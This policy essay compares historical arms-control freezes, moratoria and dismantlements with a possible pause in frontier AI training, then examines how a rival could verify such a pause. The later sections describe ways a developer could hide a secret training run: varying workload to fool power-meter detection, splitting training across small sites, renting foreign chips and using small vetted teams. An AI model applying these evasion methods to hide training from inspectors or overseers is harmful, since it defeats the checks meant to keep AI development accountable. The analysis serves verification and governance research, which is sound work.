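Soviet leaders may not have believed Nixon. American disinformation about a surviving secret programme reached Moscow at about the time they stepped up their own work, in January 1973. They may instead have believed him and seen a chance to get ahead. Or the renunciation may have made little difference, and they were more interested in what the new techniques of genetic engineering could do. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. Much of it comes from people who worked in the Soviet programme's civilian branch, and the National Defense University paper notes that even managers there lacked the clearance to learn about such decisions.

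If Moscow did not believe Nixon's renunciation, inspections might have helped. If it did, the renunciation was a credible signal that the Soviet Union exploited. The United States would then have been like an AI lab that destroys its chips while its rival only stops training.

### Which part did the reassuring?

Iraq shows that even thorough inspection may not be enough to reassure a rival. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations forced it to accept inspectors, who by the end of 1992 had overseen the destruction of most of its nuclear facilities. According to Kelley, Iraq cooperated fully in 2002 and 2003 in the hope of avoiding an invasion, and inspectors found no renewed nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway. Kelley helped to run those inspections and so has an interest in defending them, but an American survey after the invasion confirmed nearly all of their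 nuclear findings. The Bush administration seems to have discounted the inspectors' evidence, much as the sceptics in Kertzer and colleagues' experiments discounted costly signals from Iran.

The ratings below are rough judgements about each case.

| Case | Value of what the state gave up | Lost capability | Outside verification | Were rivals reassured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Low | Partial, since the uranium stayed | None of the dismantling itself; thorough afterwards | Yes, after the inspections |
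| INF Treaty | High, especially for Moscow | Partial, since a similar missile stayed in production | Continuous until 2001 | Largely, for about two decades |
| Libya | Low | Large for so small a programme | Good but brief | Yes |
| American biological weapons | Moderate | Large at first | None | Apparently not |
| Iraq | Not a voluntary sacrifice | Nearly complete | Very intrusive | Not the United States |

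The size of the sacrifice seems to have mattered least. South Africa and Libya reassured other governments by giving up weapons programs they no longer had much use for, while the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and still had to admit inspectors. This is roughly what signaling theory predicts, since a sacrifice shows sincerity only if it would have hurt an insincere state more than a sincere one.

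Inspection often meets that condition. An honest government gives up some privacy when it opens a factory to inspectors, while a cheating one may lose its whole secret programme. But honest governments can also have things to hide. South Africa would not let the IAEA ask about its foreign suppliers, because the answers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country. Kelley thinks Libya withheld documents mainly to conceal corruption. A developer that refuses to open its code to inspectors might likewise be protecting trade secrets.

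Giving up capability reassured others mainly because the loss lasted. If Libya had stopped cooperating in 2004, it still would not have had its centrifuges back, whereas the INF inspectors could reassure Washington about Votkinsk only while they were there. How much a state had to give up also depended on how far others already trusted it. Kelley points out that South Africa could keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under ordinary inspection, while Libya had to give up even a single cylinder of uranium gas that was useless in a bomb without further enrichment.

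That trust had political causes too. South Africa was ending apartheid and Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union, so other governments had reasons besides disarmament to trust both countries more. With so few cases, nobody can say how much the inspections would have achieved without those changes. A developer that paused while its government still treated AI as a race would not have the help of similar political changes.

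### What survives, and how long rebuilding takes

Dismantling a weapon does not remove the knowledge of how to build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) cited reports that South African weapons scientists had gone to work in the Middle East. In 1993 Kelley's team found that one of the former bomb factories was making magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges. Kelley suspects this work helped the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which later supplied Libya.

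The IAEA team in South Africa counted a part as destroyed if, for example, restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one, so rebuilding did not have to be impossible. The team applied a similar standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari desert, which workers filled with sand and concrete plugs in July 1993. An idle data centre would fail this standard, because switching it back on is far quicker than building another.

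The time South Africa took to build its first bombs suggests how long it would have needed to rebuild. It began constructing its enrichment plant in 1971 and had enough uranium for one bomb in the second half of 1979, more than eight years later. Making the rest of a bomb was much faster. Engineers finished their first device, without its uranium, in 1977 and built a smaller one the next year. With its uranium and some of its old staff, the country could perhaps have made another crude bomb in a year or two, but without the uranium it would probably have needed most of a decade.

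Other weapons had different bottlenecks. The Soviet Union could probably have produced a few SS-20s within months, but replacing all 654 would have taken years. Biological agents multiply, so a laboratory that had kept a small sample could have regrown a stock quickly, though it would also have needed a factory and munitions.

A developer can restart training within days, but a rival has longer than that to respond, because the model it fears still has to be finished. In the earlier example of a run halted with two months left, the breakout time was a little over two months. South Africa would have needed at least five times as long to build a bomb with the uranium it kept, and roughly forty times as long if it had given the uranium up.

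## Freezes and test moratoria: how rivals read restraint that was easy to undo

A state that stops nuclear tests but keeps its bombs, test site and scientists can easily resume, much like a developer with an idle data centre. Governments have tried such halts many times since 1958. Some rivals matched them within days, and others called them propaganda. The United States dismissed a Soviet test halt in 1985 but answered a later one in 1992 by halting its own tests.

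### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start its own, Hardtack, so American officials saw the announcement as a trick. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. By then President Dwight Eisenhower had promised to suspend American tests as soon as Hardtack was over. From November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated a treaty.

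A history in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, calls this halt "unpoliced". Each side could detect the other's large explosions from fallout and tremors, but could easily miss small underground ones and had no inspectors at the other's test sites. Both sides also kept working on weapons. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that it would continue weapons research in the meantime. Physicists at Los Alamos used this freedom to run more than thirty secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields.

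On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. In July, Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists to prepare. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later, but the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. Both countries had kept the ability to restart, but the Soviet Union gained several months by preparing in secret. An AI developer that spent a pause preparing its next big training run could gain a similar advantage over a rival that had really stopped.

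Moscow had an excuse, since France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960. American officials remembered the episode as a betrayal. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the diplomat Jack Matlock recalls that many of Ronald Reagan's officials were determined "never to be taken in again". But the episode did not prevent a new agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Within two months the three governments had signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

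### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would halt all its nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until January, or longer if the United States joined in. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev renewed the halt four times. The Soviet Union went almost 19 months without a test, while the United States carried out more than 20. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987) recounts that the United States carried out its first test of 1987 on 3 February and the Soviet Union resumed testing three weeks later.

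Washington objected mainly to the timing. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the same charge, and some officials believed that Moscow had run an unusual number of tests just before stopping. The LessWrong commenter who asked whether Anthropic's delay was part of a natural cycle had much the same suspicion.

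That suspicion was reasonable for a five-month halt, but it explains a 19-month one much less well, because a country that has finished one year's tests would normally begin the next year's. Each time Gorbachev renewed the halt, he gave up more that he could not get back, yet American officials hardly changed their interpretation. After the renewal of August 1986, analysts at the FBIS (1986), a government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev's speech was aimed mainly at Reagan's Western critics.

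The halt would also have restricted the United States more than the Soviet Union, because Reagan was building a new generation of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had largely finished its own modernisation. Some American officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They were probably partly right. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet briefing paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit that described how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons.

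Gorbachev wrote to Reagan about the test moratorium on 28 July and announced it publicly the next day, which Matlock called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". The White House also rushed to invite Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, and told the press about the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Each government took the other's haste to claim credit as a sign of bad faith.

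A more tactful offer from Gorbachev would probably not have produced a joint halt to nuclear testing. The State Department had already refused one in December 1984, when a private group in Washington suggested it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (1985) stated that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons for as long as it and its allies relied on them. The American government would have given the same answer even if it had believed everything Gorbachev said, so its refusal to match him is poor evidence about whether his signal was credible.

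The United States responded more to the Soviet offer of inspections than to the Soviet halt in testing. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. "Suddenly, the Administration began listening," Time reported. Two weeks later the White House still rejected a moratorium, citing the "some 40 explosions" with which the Soviet Union had ended the last one (Reagan Library, 1985). But four days after that, Reagan issued a directive approving a meeting of experts on verification. In July 1986 a private American group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. Government experts from the two countries met six times over the following year. In 1988 they measured each other's explosions, and in 1990 the two governments ratified two treaties limiting nuclear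 tests, which had been awaiting ratification since the 1970s.

The moratorium itself seems to have changed some minds. Bidgood and Revill quote the political scientist Alan Collins, who thinks that Soviet persistence "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". They also quote Goldstein and Freeman, who found that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, allied countries and a few of Reagan's officials. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), a reply to Collins, agrees that Gorbachev's strategy of small conciliatory steps helped to end the military confrontation, but argues that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Collins and his critic both identify this strategy with Osgood's GRIT.

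The moratorium's effect on trust is hard to isolate because Gorbachev was doing so much else. By the end of 1987 he had accepted American inspectors at a missile factory and agreed to destroy far more missiles than the United States did. Those were better reasons than the moratorium to trust him more in 1988 than in 1985. The moratorium probably helped by keeping test limits on the agenda until the two sides found something they could agree to measure. That was useful, but it took years, and the United States never matched the moratorium.

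### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, cancel several new missiles and take its strategic bombers off alert. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, and invited it to take similar steps.

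Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take heavy bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the pledges for Russia in January. According to NTI, the two countries may have withdrawn 17,000 weapons from service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to then.

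Only some of the restraint in the exchange was easy to undo. Air force crews could soon have put the bombers back on alert, and a stored warhead can return to a ship, but nobody could reuse a dismantled shell. Neither side could check much of this. The pledges were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections, and the two countries have never turned them into a treaty. In a November 1991 analysis, held by the National Security Archive, the CIA expected the Soviet withdrawals to take at least several years.

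Bush's offer was a fairly weak signal by the usual standards of signaling theory. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of the weapons, and Bush was looking for ways to save money. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Gorbachev accepted the offer in 1991 even though it plainly suited the United States, whereas Americans had dismissed a Soviet halt in 1985 because it seemed to suit the Soviet Union.

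The difference in 1991 was that cutting nuclear weapons suited Gorbachev too. That August, Soviet officials had held him captive for three days in a failed coup, and both governments had become afraid of losing track of the thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, found that Moscow's reasons for responding closely matched Washington's. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Neither side stood to gain much by keeping its nuclear artillery after the other had scrapped its own, so neither had to worry much about being cheated.

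Relations were also far better. The two presidents had signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July, and their governments had cooperated in opposing Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Even so, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote that many senior officials doubted the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that Bush also did better because he explained his plan first. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. They sensibly advise governments to discuss such steps privately before announcing them, but Gorbachev got only a few hours' notice in 1991, while Reagan had received a day's notice in 1985. The 1991 call may have mattered because Bush and Gorbachev had known each other for six years. A chief executive who first called a rival laboratory on the morning of a pause could not expect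 the same result.

### The American test moratorium since 1992

Washington refused for 19 months to join Gorbachev's earlier test halt, but his one-year halt of 1991 led members of both parties in Congress to propose an American one, which became law in October 1992. Bush opposed the provision but signed the spending bill that contained it. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. Washington accepted a halt only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the arms race had ended.

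The American halt was meant to be reversible. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes it as voluntary and notes that the government has kept the ability to resume testing in Nevada. But that ability has faded. In 1961 the United States needed ten days to carry out an underground test. It would now need at least 36 months to resume contained tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025). Experienced test crews retire, and tunnels and instruments need rebuilding. A long pause in AI training might also become harder to reverse if staff left and chips aged, though not if the company spent the time training smaller models and serving customers.

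Other countries stopped as well. Russia has not carried out a confirmed test since the Soviet test of 1990, and France and China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium after testing in May 1998. North Korea's last test was in September 2017. Spaulding (2026) calculated in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945 in January 2026.

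The arrangement has come under strain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Axios' *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says* (2025) noted that there were no public reports of full tests by Russia or China. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now. The Deep Cuts brief *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes the accusations and denials that followed, and puts the risk of renewed testing at its highest in decades. Bidgood and Revill, writing later that year, still count the American moratorium as unbroken.

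The halt in nuclear testing has probably lasted because the nuclear powers have had little to gain by ending it. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China fewer than fifty, so China would learn more from new tests than the United States would. The United States also replaced tests with computer models and laboratory experiments, which let its scientists maintain the weapons. These substitutes make the halt easier to accept, but they can also lead to disputes between rivals, because an outsider cannot easily tell a permitted experiment from a very small forbidden explosion.

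### Iran and North Korea: frozen at one site, busy at another

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment. The parties disagreed about what the suspension covered, and for a time Iran went on making centrifuge parts. A second agreement in November 2004 extended the suspension to making those parts and to conversion, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. IAEA inspectors sealed the equipment. In August 2005 Iran rejected a European offer and restarted conversion, and by the following February it was enriching uranium again. It broke the seals with inspectors present, so other governments knew at once.

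The Europeans took the suspension seriously enough to negotiate and to keep Iran's case away from the UN Security Council. The United States stayed suspicious, with some reason. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that Iran had been installing equipment at its conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks. Iran had halted the step it had mastered least and used the time to finish the step before it. Similarly, an AI developer could put off pretraining while it solved a problem with its data or chips, then start a better run than it could have before.

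American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also stopped designing a nuclear warhead in the autumn of 2003. This was a bigger concession than the suspension, but Iran could not take credit for it without admitting that it had been designing one.

North Korea's freeze was better monitored and lasted longer. Under an agreement with the United States in October 1994, it shut down its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and its plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed on the site. In exchange, the United States and its partners supplied heavy fuel oil and promised two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze broke down in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors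 and restarted the reactor within about two months. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

The freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium programme a great deal. The reactor made no new plutonium for eight years, and the two larger ones, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. But the United States learned almost nothing from the freeze about what North Korea was doing elsewhere, and critics see the episode as proof that a freeze only postpones cheating.

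In June 2008, during a later round of talks, North Korea invited foreign television crews to watch it blow up the reactor's cooling tower. The demolition was highly visible, but it did not remove North Korea's ability to make plutonium for a bomb. In 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again and extracted plutonium from spent fuel, and in 2013 it restarted the reactor, cooling it with water pumped from the river. Similarly, an AI developer could invite cameras to watch it close one data centre and still be able to resume work if it kept its weights and could rent chips elsewhere.

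### Pledges that rivals did not take up

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and scattered debris across busy orbits. The pledge did not require the United States to give up any missiles, but a violation would be hard to hide because anyone with good radar can see the debris.

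By the end of 2022, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The rest of the European Union followed. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging all states to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, so most of the states that made the pledge had no such testing to give up.

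Russia and China objected that the United States had already shown that its weapon worked and was keeping it. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the source of the proposal was also a problem, because Moscow and Beijing now oppose a sensible measure more strongly if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. If he is right, Beijing might be more receptive to an AI pause that began in Seoul or Geneva than to one that began in San Francisco.

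The United States and its allies were just as unmoved when Russia proposed the restraint. After Washington announced in 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges until American ones appeared in the same region. Western governments believed Russia had already deployed such a missile, so they thought the offer would freeze a Russian advantage. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst writing in the same study, argues that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he concedes that Russia may instead have lacked the industrial capacity to deploy more missiles.

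### What the matched steps had in common

| Halt | Time needed to resume | Could rivals see it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Days for small tests, months for large ones | Large explosions, but not preparations | Matched, then broken |
| Soviet tests, 1985–87 | Three weeks or less | Mostly | Not matched, but led to talks |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Short for alerts, long for destroyed weapons | Very little | Matched in eight days |
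| American tests since 1992 | Now about three years | Large explosions | Others also stopped |
| Iranian enrichment, 2003–05 | Weeks to months | Yes, at declared sites | European talks, American doubt |
| North Korean plutonium, 1994–2002 | About two months | Yes, at Yongbyon | Matched with fuel oil |
| Russian missiles, 2019–25 | Unclear | Disputed | Dismissed |
| Anti-satellite tests since 2022 | Probably short | Yes | Joined by allies, not by rivals |

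The rival's own interests explain more of this pattern than anything done by the state that showed restraint. Gorbachev matched Bush because he also wanted those weapons locked up, and Reagan refused to match Gorbachev's moratorium because he wanted to test. Similarly, a rival laboratory may match even a fairly weak pause if it has its own reasons to slow down, such as an accident or a shortage of chips, but it probably won't match a strong one if it is about to finish its best model.

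Several halts held because both sides had just finished a test series, even though stopping at that point looks self-serving. The United States and the Soviet Union had each just completed a series in 1958, and again before the 1963 treaty. India and Pakistan stopped within weeks of each other in 1998, and neither has tested since. Halts failed to attract rivals when only one side had finished, as in 1985 and 2022. An American developer that pauses after training a new model is asking a Chinese developer that is months behind to stop before training its own. A pause would have a better chance if both had recently released a model.

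Being able to verify restraint made less difference than one might expect. Rivals matched the 1991 pledges without being able to check them, and the North Korean freeze collapsed despite the inspectors at Yongbyon. Inspection matters most when cheating would bring large gains, as it certainly would in an AI race but would not have in 1991. Even then, inspections have to cover the activities that could replace the halted one.

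Persistence alone did not get a rival to reciprocate in the 1980s, and concessions that require real sacrifice do not have a much better record. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want reciprocation to choose steps that involve such sacrifice and are hard to reverse, but their cases support this only loosely. The 1991 offer included permanent cuts, but it came amid so much goodwill and shared fear that a softer offer might have worked too. American biological disarmament was harder to undo than any test moratorium, yet the Soviet Union still expanded its secret programme.

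### Why these cases cannot give odds

Historians are more likely to write about halts that led to a treaty or a betrayal than about a government that quietly slowed a weapons programme, got no reply and sped it up again. Nobody has a list of those quieter attempts. Bidgood and Revill warn that their three cases, all American or Soviet, are too few to generalise from. Adding the other cases here does not remove the selection bias, since they are well known for the same reasons. The share of matched rows in the table, about half, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often reversible pauses succeed.

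Governments also choose when to show restraint. Bush made his offer when relations were excellent and Moscow was short of money, the conditions in which a Soviet leader was most likely to accept almost any offer. If leaders tend to show restraint when they expect a good response, the historical record will make restraint look more persuasive than it is.

A rival's matching step does not show that the first step caused it. Washington and Moscow were both reacting to the August coup, and Soviet forces were already leaving Eastern Europe. Gorbachev might have secured many of the same weapons without Bush's announcement, though later and with less publicity. The best evidence that the announcement mattered is how closely Gorbachev's list of measures resembled Bush's, including central storage of naval weapons and a single command for strategic forces. This suggests that the announcement influenced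 what Moscow did and when, even if it had little effect on whether Moscow trusted the United States.

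## What outsiders can see of a pause, and how fast it can end

Outsiders can tell when a country has stopped its large nuclear tests, because the tremors stop. A halt in AI training is harder to confirm. Outsiders can't see what the chips are doing, and if the developer gives them other work, the building keeps drawing power and giving off heat. A rival that can't tell a real pause from a fake one has only the announcement to go on, and a developer could announce a pause without stopping.

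### The two claims a rival has to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier has to establish both that a developer's declared computing matches its description and follows the rules, and that the developer has no undeclared large-scale computing. Undeclared work could run on chips the verifier already knows about or in a data centre it doesn't know about. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise want declarations to be "correct and complete".

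Baker and colleagues judge a system of checks by its weakest part, because that is where a cheat will look. For a pause, the weakest part is likely to be completeness, meaning whether the checks cover all the relevant chips. A company can show that one cluster spent October serving customers, but to show that it trained no frontier model that month, it has to account for every large group of chips it owns or rents.

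Both reports mostly consider parties that have agreed to let others check them. A company that only announces a pause gives foreign inspectors no right to enter, so a foreign government has to rely on what it can gather itself, such as satellite images and intelligence. Harack and colleagues think these can show in broad terms how another country is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing.

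### Satellite images and chip counts

The research group Epoch AI finds large data centres partly by their cooling equipment, which is hard to hide, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The number and type of cooling units also indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant that they were turning.

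Pictures like these would probably reveal the shutdown of a whole site. But a developer that has stopped training can use the same chips to serve customers. Suppose a building would look busy in 90 per cent of real pauses and in all fake ones. An observer who first thought the pause was 50 per cent likely to be real should still think it 47 per cent likely after seeing a busy building.

Heat also shows little about what kind of work a data centre is doing. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one showing activity inside a bitcoin mining company's large data centre in Texas. The heat shows that the machines are working, but it would look much the same if they were training a model.

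Public images may also be too infrequent to catch a short pause. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a dated log of the site, has no entries between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, and has gaps of about ten weeks later in 2026. A six-week halt could begin and end between two entries. Governments with their own satellites can look much more often, but they would still see only whether the site was operating.

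A rival can count a developer's chips to learn what it could do after restarting, and look at its new orders for signs of what it expects to do. But the count is the same whether the pause is real or fake, and it is incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, in a search limited to large facilities. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

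Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to search. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the search for hidden chips will therefore be the first check to fail.

A developer may not need one large hidden site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A Chinese developer could also rent chips abroad, which someone watching data centres in Inner Mongolia would not see. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign cloud computing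 at the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

### Telling training from serving

During a large training run, thousands of chips repeat a cycle of calculating together and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that answer customers' requests have no such shared rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to track this rhythm, even when the rhythm drifts, using readings from a single meter for a whole data centre.

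In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of runs. In small training experiments, this trick also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

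Only a cheat would have to pay for that extra computing, so a developer's willingness to accept a meter would itself be informative.

But the method needs a meter on site that the operator cannot tamper with, so a foreign government could not use it without permission. It detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm will set it off. It also looks for one dominant run, which in the simulations took nine-tenths of the power available for AI work, and treats several smaller runs as normal background. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would probably be hard to identify work reliably from power readings if a state was determined to cheat. The new results are more encouraging, but they come from simulated data centres, and real ones may be messier.

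Moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning would be harder to spot. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which involves the same kind of computation as answering customers. Its power readings may therefore resemble those from serving customers more closely than pretraining's do. Even a rival that identified the work correctly might not be able to call it cheating, because a company that promised only to delay pretraining can keep improving its existing models without breaking its promise. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but accept that agreements may eventually have to cover the later stages.

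### Releases, staff and outside evaluators

Rivals can easily watch release dates, but these are a slow and misleading guide to whether training has stopped. A developer that really stops training today may keep releasing finished models for months, while one that trains in secret can keep its new model for internal use. Baker and colleagues add that testing public products cannot reveal models a company never releases, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and change its behaviour.

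Staff know much more than outsiders. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google for Gemini. If 300 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be about 95 per cent. With only ten people, it would be about 10 per cent. Colleagues' decisions are not independent, since they share loyalties and fears, but a cheat is clearly less likely to be exposed if it uses a small, vetted team.

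Research on better training methods, which can continue during a pause, may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so the checks would not detect much of this research. Many developers would not consider the research a breach. Reports from staff may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know about each project.

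Some rivals could rely on leaks more than others. Competing American laboratories hire from the same pool of engineers, so they would probably hear about a fake pause fairly soon. Chinese officials would have to judge whether an anonymous employee quoted in an American newspaper was honest and had been told the truth.

Outside evaluators with the employee-level access Amodei proposed could see the most, including the schedule of training runs, what the researchers were working on and what the company planned to do when the pause ended. But evaluators who came to test models for dangerous behaviour might have no right to see the chip schedule, and they would know little about undisclosed work on rented chips. They would be much better able to check that a company's declarations were correct than that they were complete.

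### What is possible now

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They thought monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take years. Baker and colleagues expected that checks on chips and sensors could still be evaded until researchers made substantial progress.

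Other methods need less preparation. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if given permission, but that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. Baker and colleagues thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could also start soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

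Some of this work has advanced since, but Kimpson and colleagues were still using simulated power readings in October 2026. A pause of a few weeks or months that began now would have to rely mainly on inspectors, employees and evaluators. Companies may refuse to give outsiders access for fear of exposing trade secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argued that new tools could make rules credible without such exposure, which would remove a dishonest developer's best excuse for refusing inspection.

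Inspectors could check a complete shutdown more easily than a pause that leaves chips running. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can confirm a site's power is off even when they cannot work out what running chips are doing. A developer that switched off a cluster under observation would therefore prove more about that cluster than one that kept it running for customers, but it would lose the revenue from those customers.

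### Breakout time in Iran and in AI

Seeing a rival restart is useful only if there is time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium but limited its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, so that making enough material for one bomb would take a year instead of the estimated two or three months it would have taken before the deal. That would have given inspectors time to notice an attempt and other governments time to respond.

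The LessWrong proposal to design an AI pause this way argues that if governments allowed every model that was not yet dangerous, a cheat might need only a short burst of training to build one that was. The proposal aims to keep a skilled and well-funded team two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can develop its own successors without human help or can help people carry out biological attacks. The author wants one year of warning but set a longer target because the estimate could easily be wrong.

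The proposal assumes that better models speed up the development of their successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous model takes less time than the fifth before it. It also treats models and chips as partly interchangeable. The author guesses that allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model with twice as many. If a more efficient training method leaked, the authority in charge would lower the limit, perhaps by ordering that the best permitted model be destroyed.

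The target is hard to reach on the essay's own figures. The essay puts self-improving AI one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing everyone where they are would not be enough. Destroying the best models' weights would set developers back only as far as the best downloadable models, which the essay places six to eight months behind. Breakout would then take between a year and a half and two years and eight months. The lower part of that range falls short of the target unless governments also restrict chips. Researchers would also remember how they built the destroyed models and could probably rebuild them faster.

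Breakout time is also hard to measure. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how far a model is from improving itself. Washington and Beijing could disagree in good faith about whether the breakout time was three years or six months.

A long breakout time also does not keep anyone in an agreement. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Its breakout time eventually fell to a few weeks. Other governments had plenty of warning, but that did not restore the limits. The essay attributes the collapse to politics rather than the deal's design, which is fair, but an AI pause would depend on the same kind of politics.

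### Can the rival respond in time?

A simple example shows how restart time, detection time and the existing gap combine. Two developers have paused, and one secretly begins to restart. Its rival notices some time later and restarts too. By the time the rival is training again, the cheat's lead is

*original lead + time to notice + rival's restart time − cheat's restart time*.

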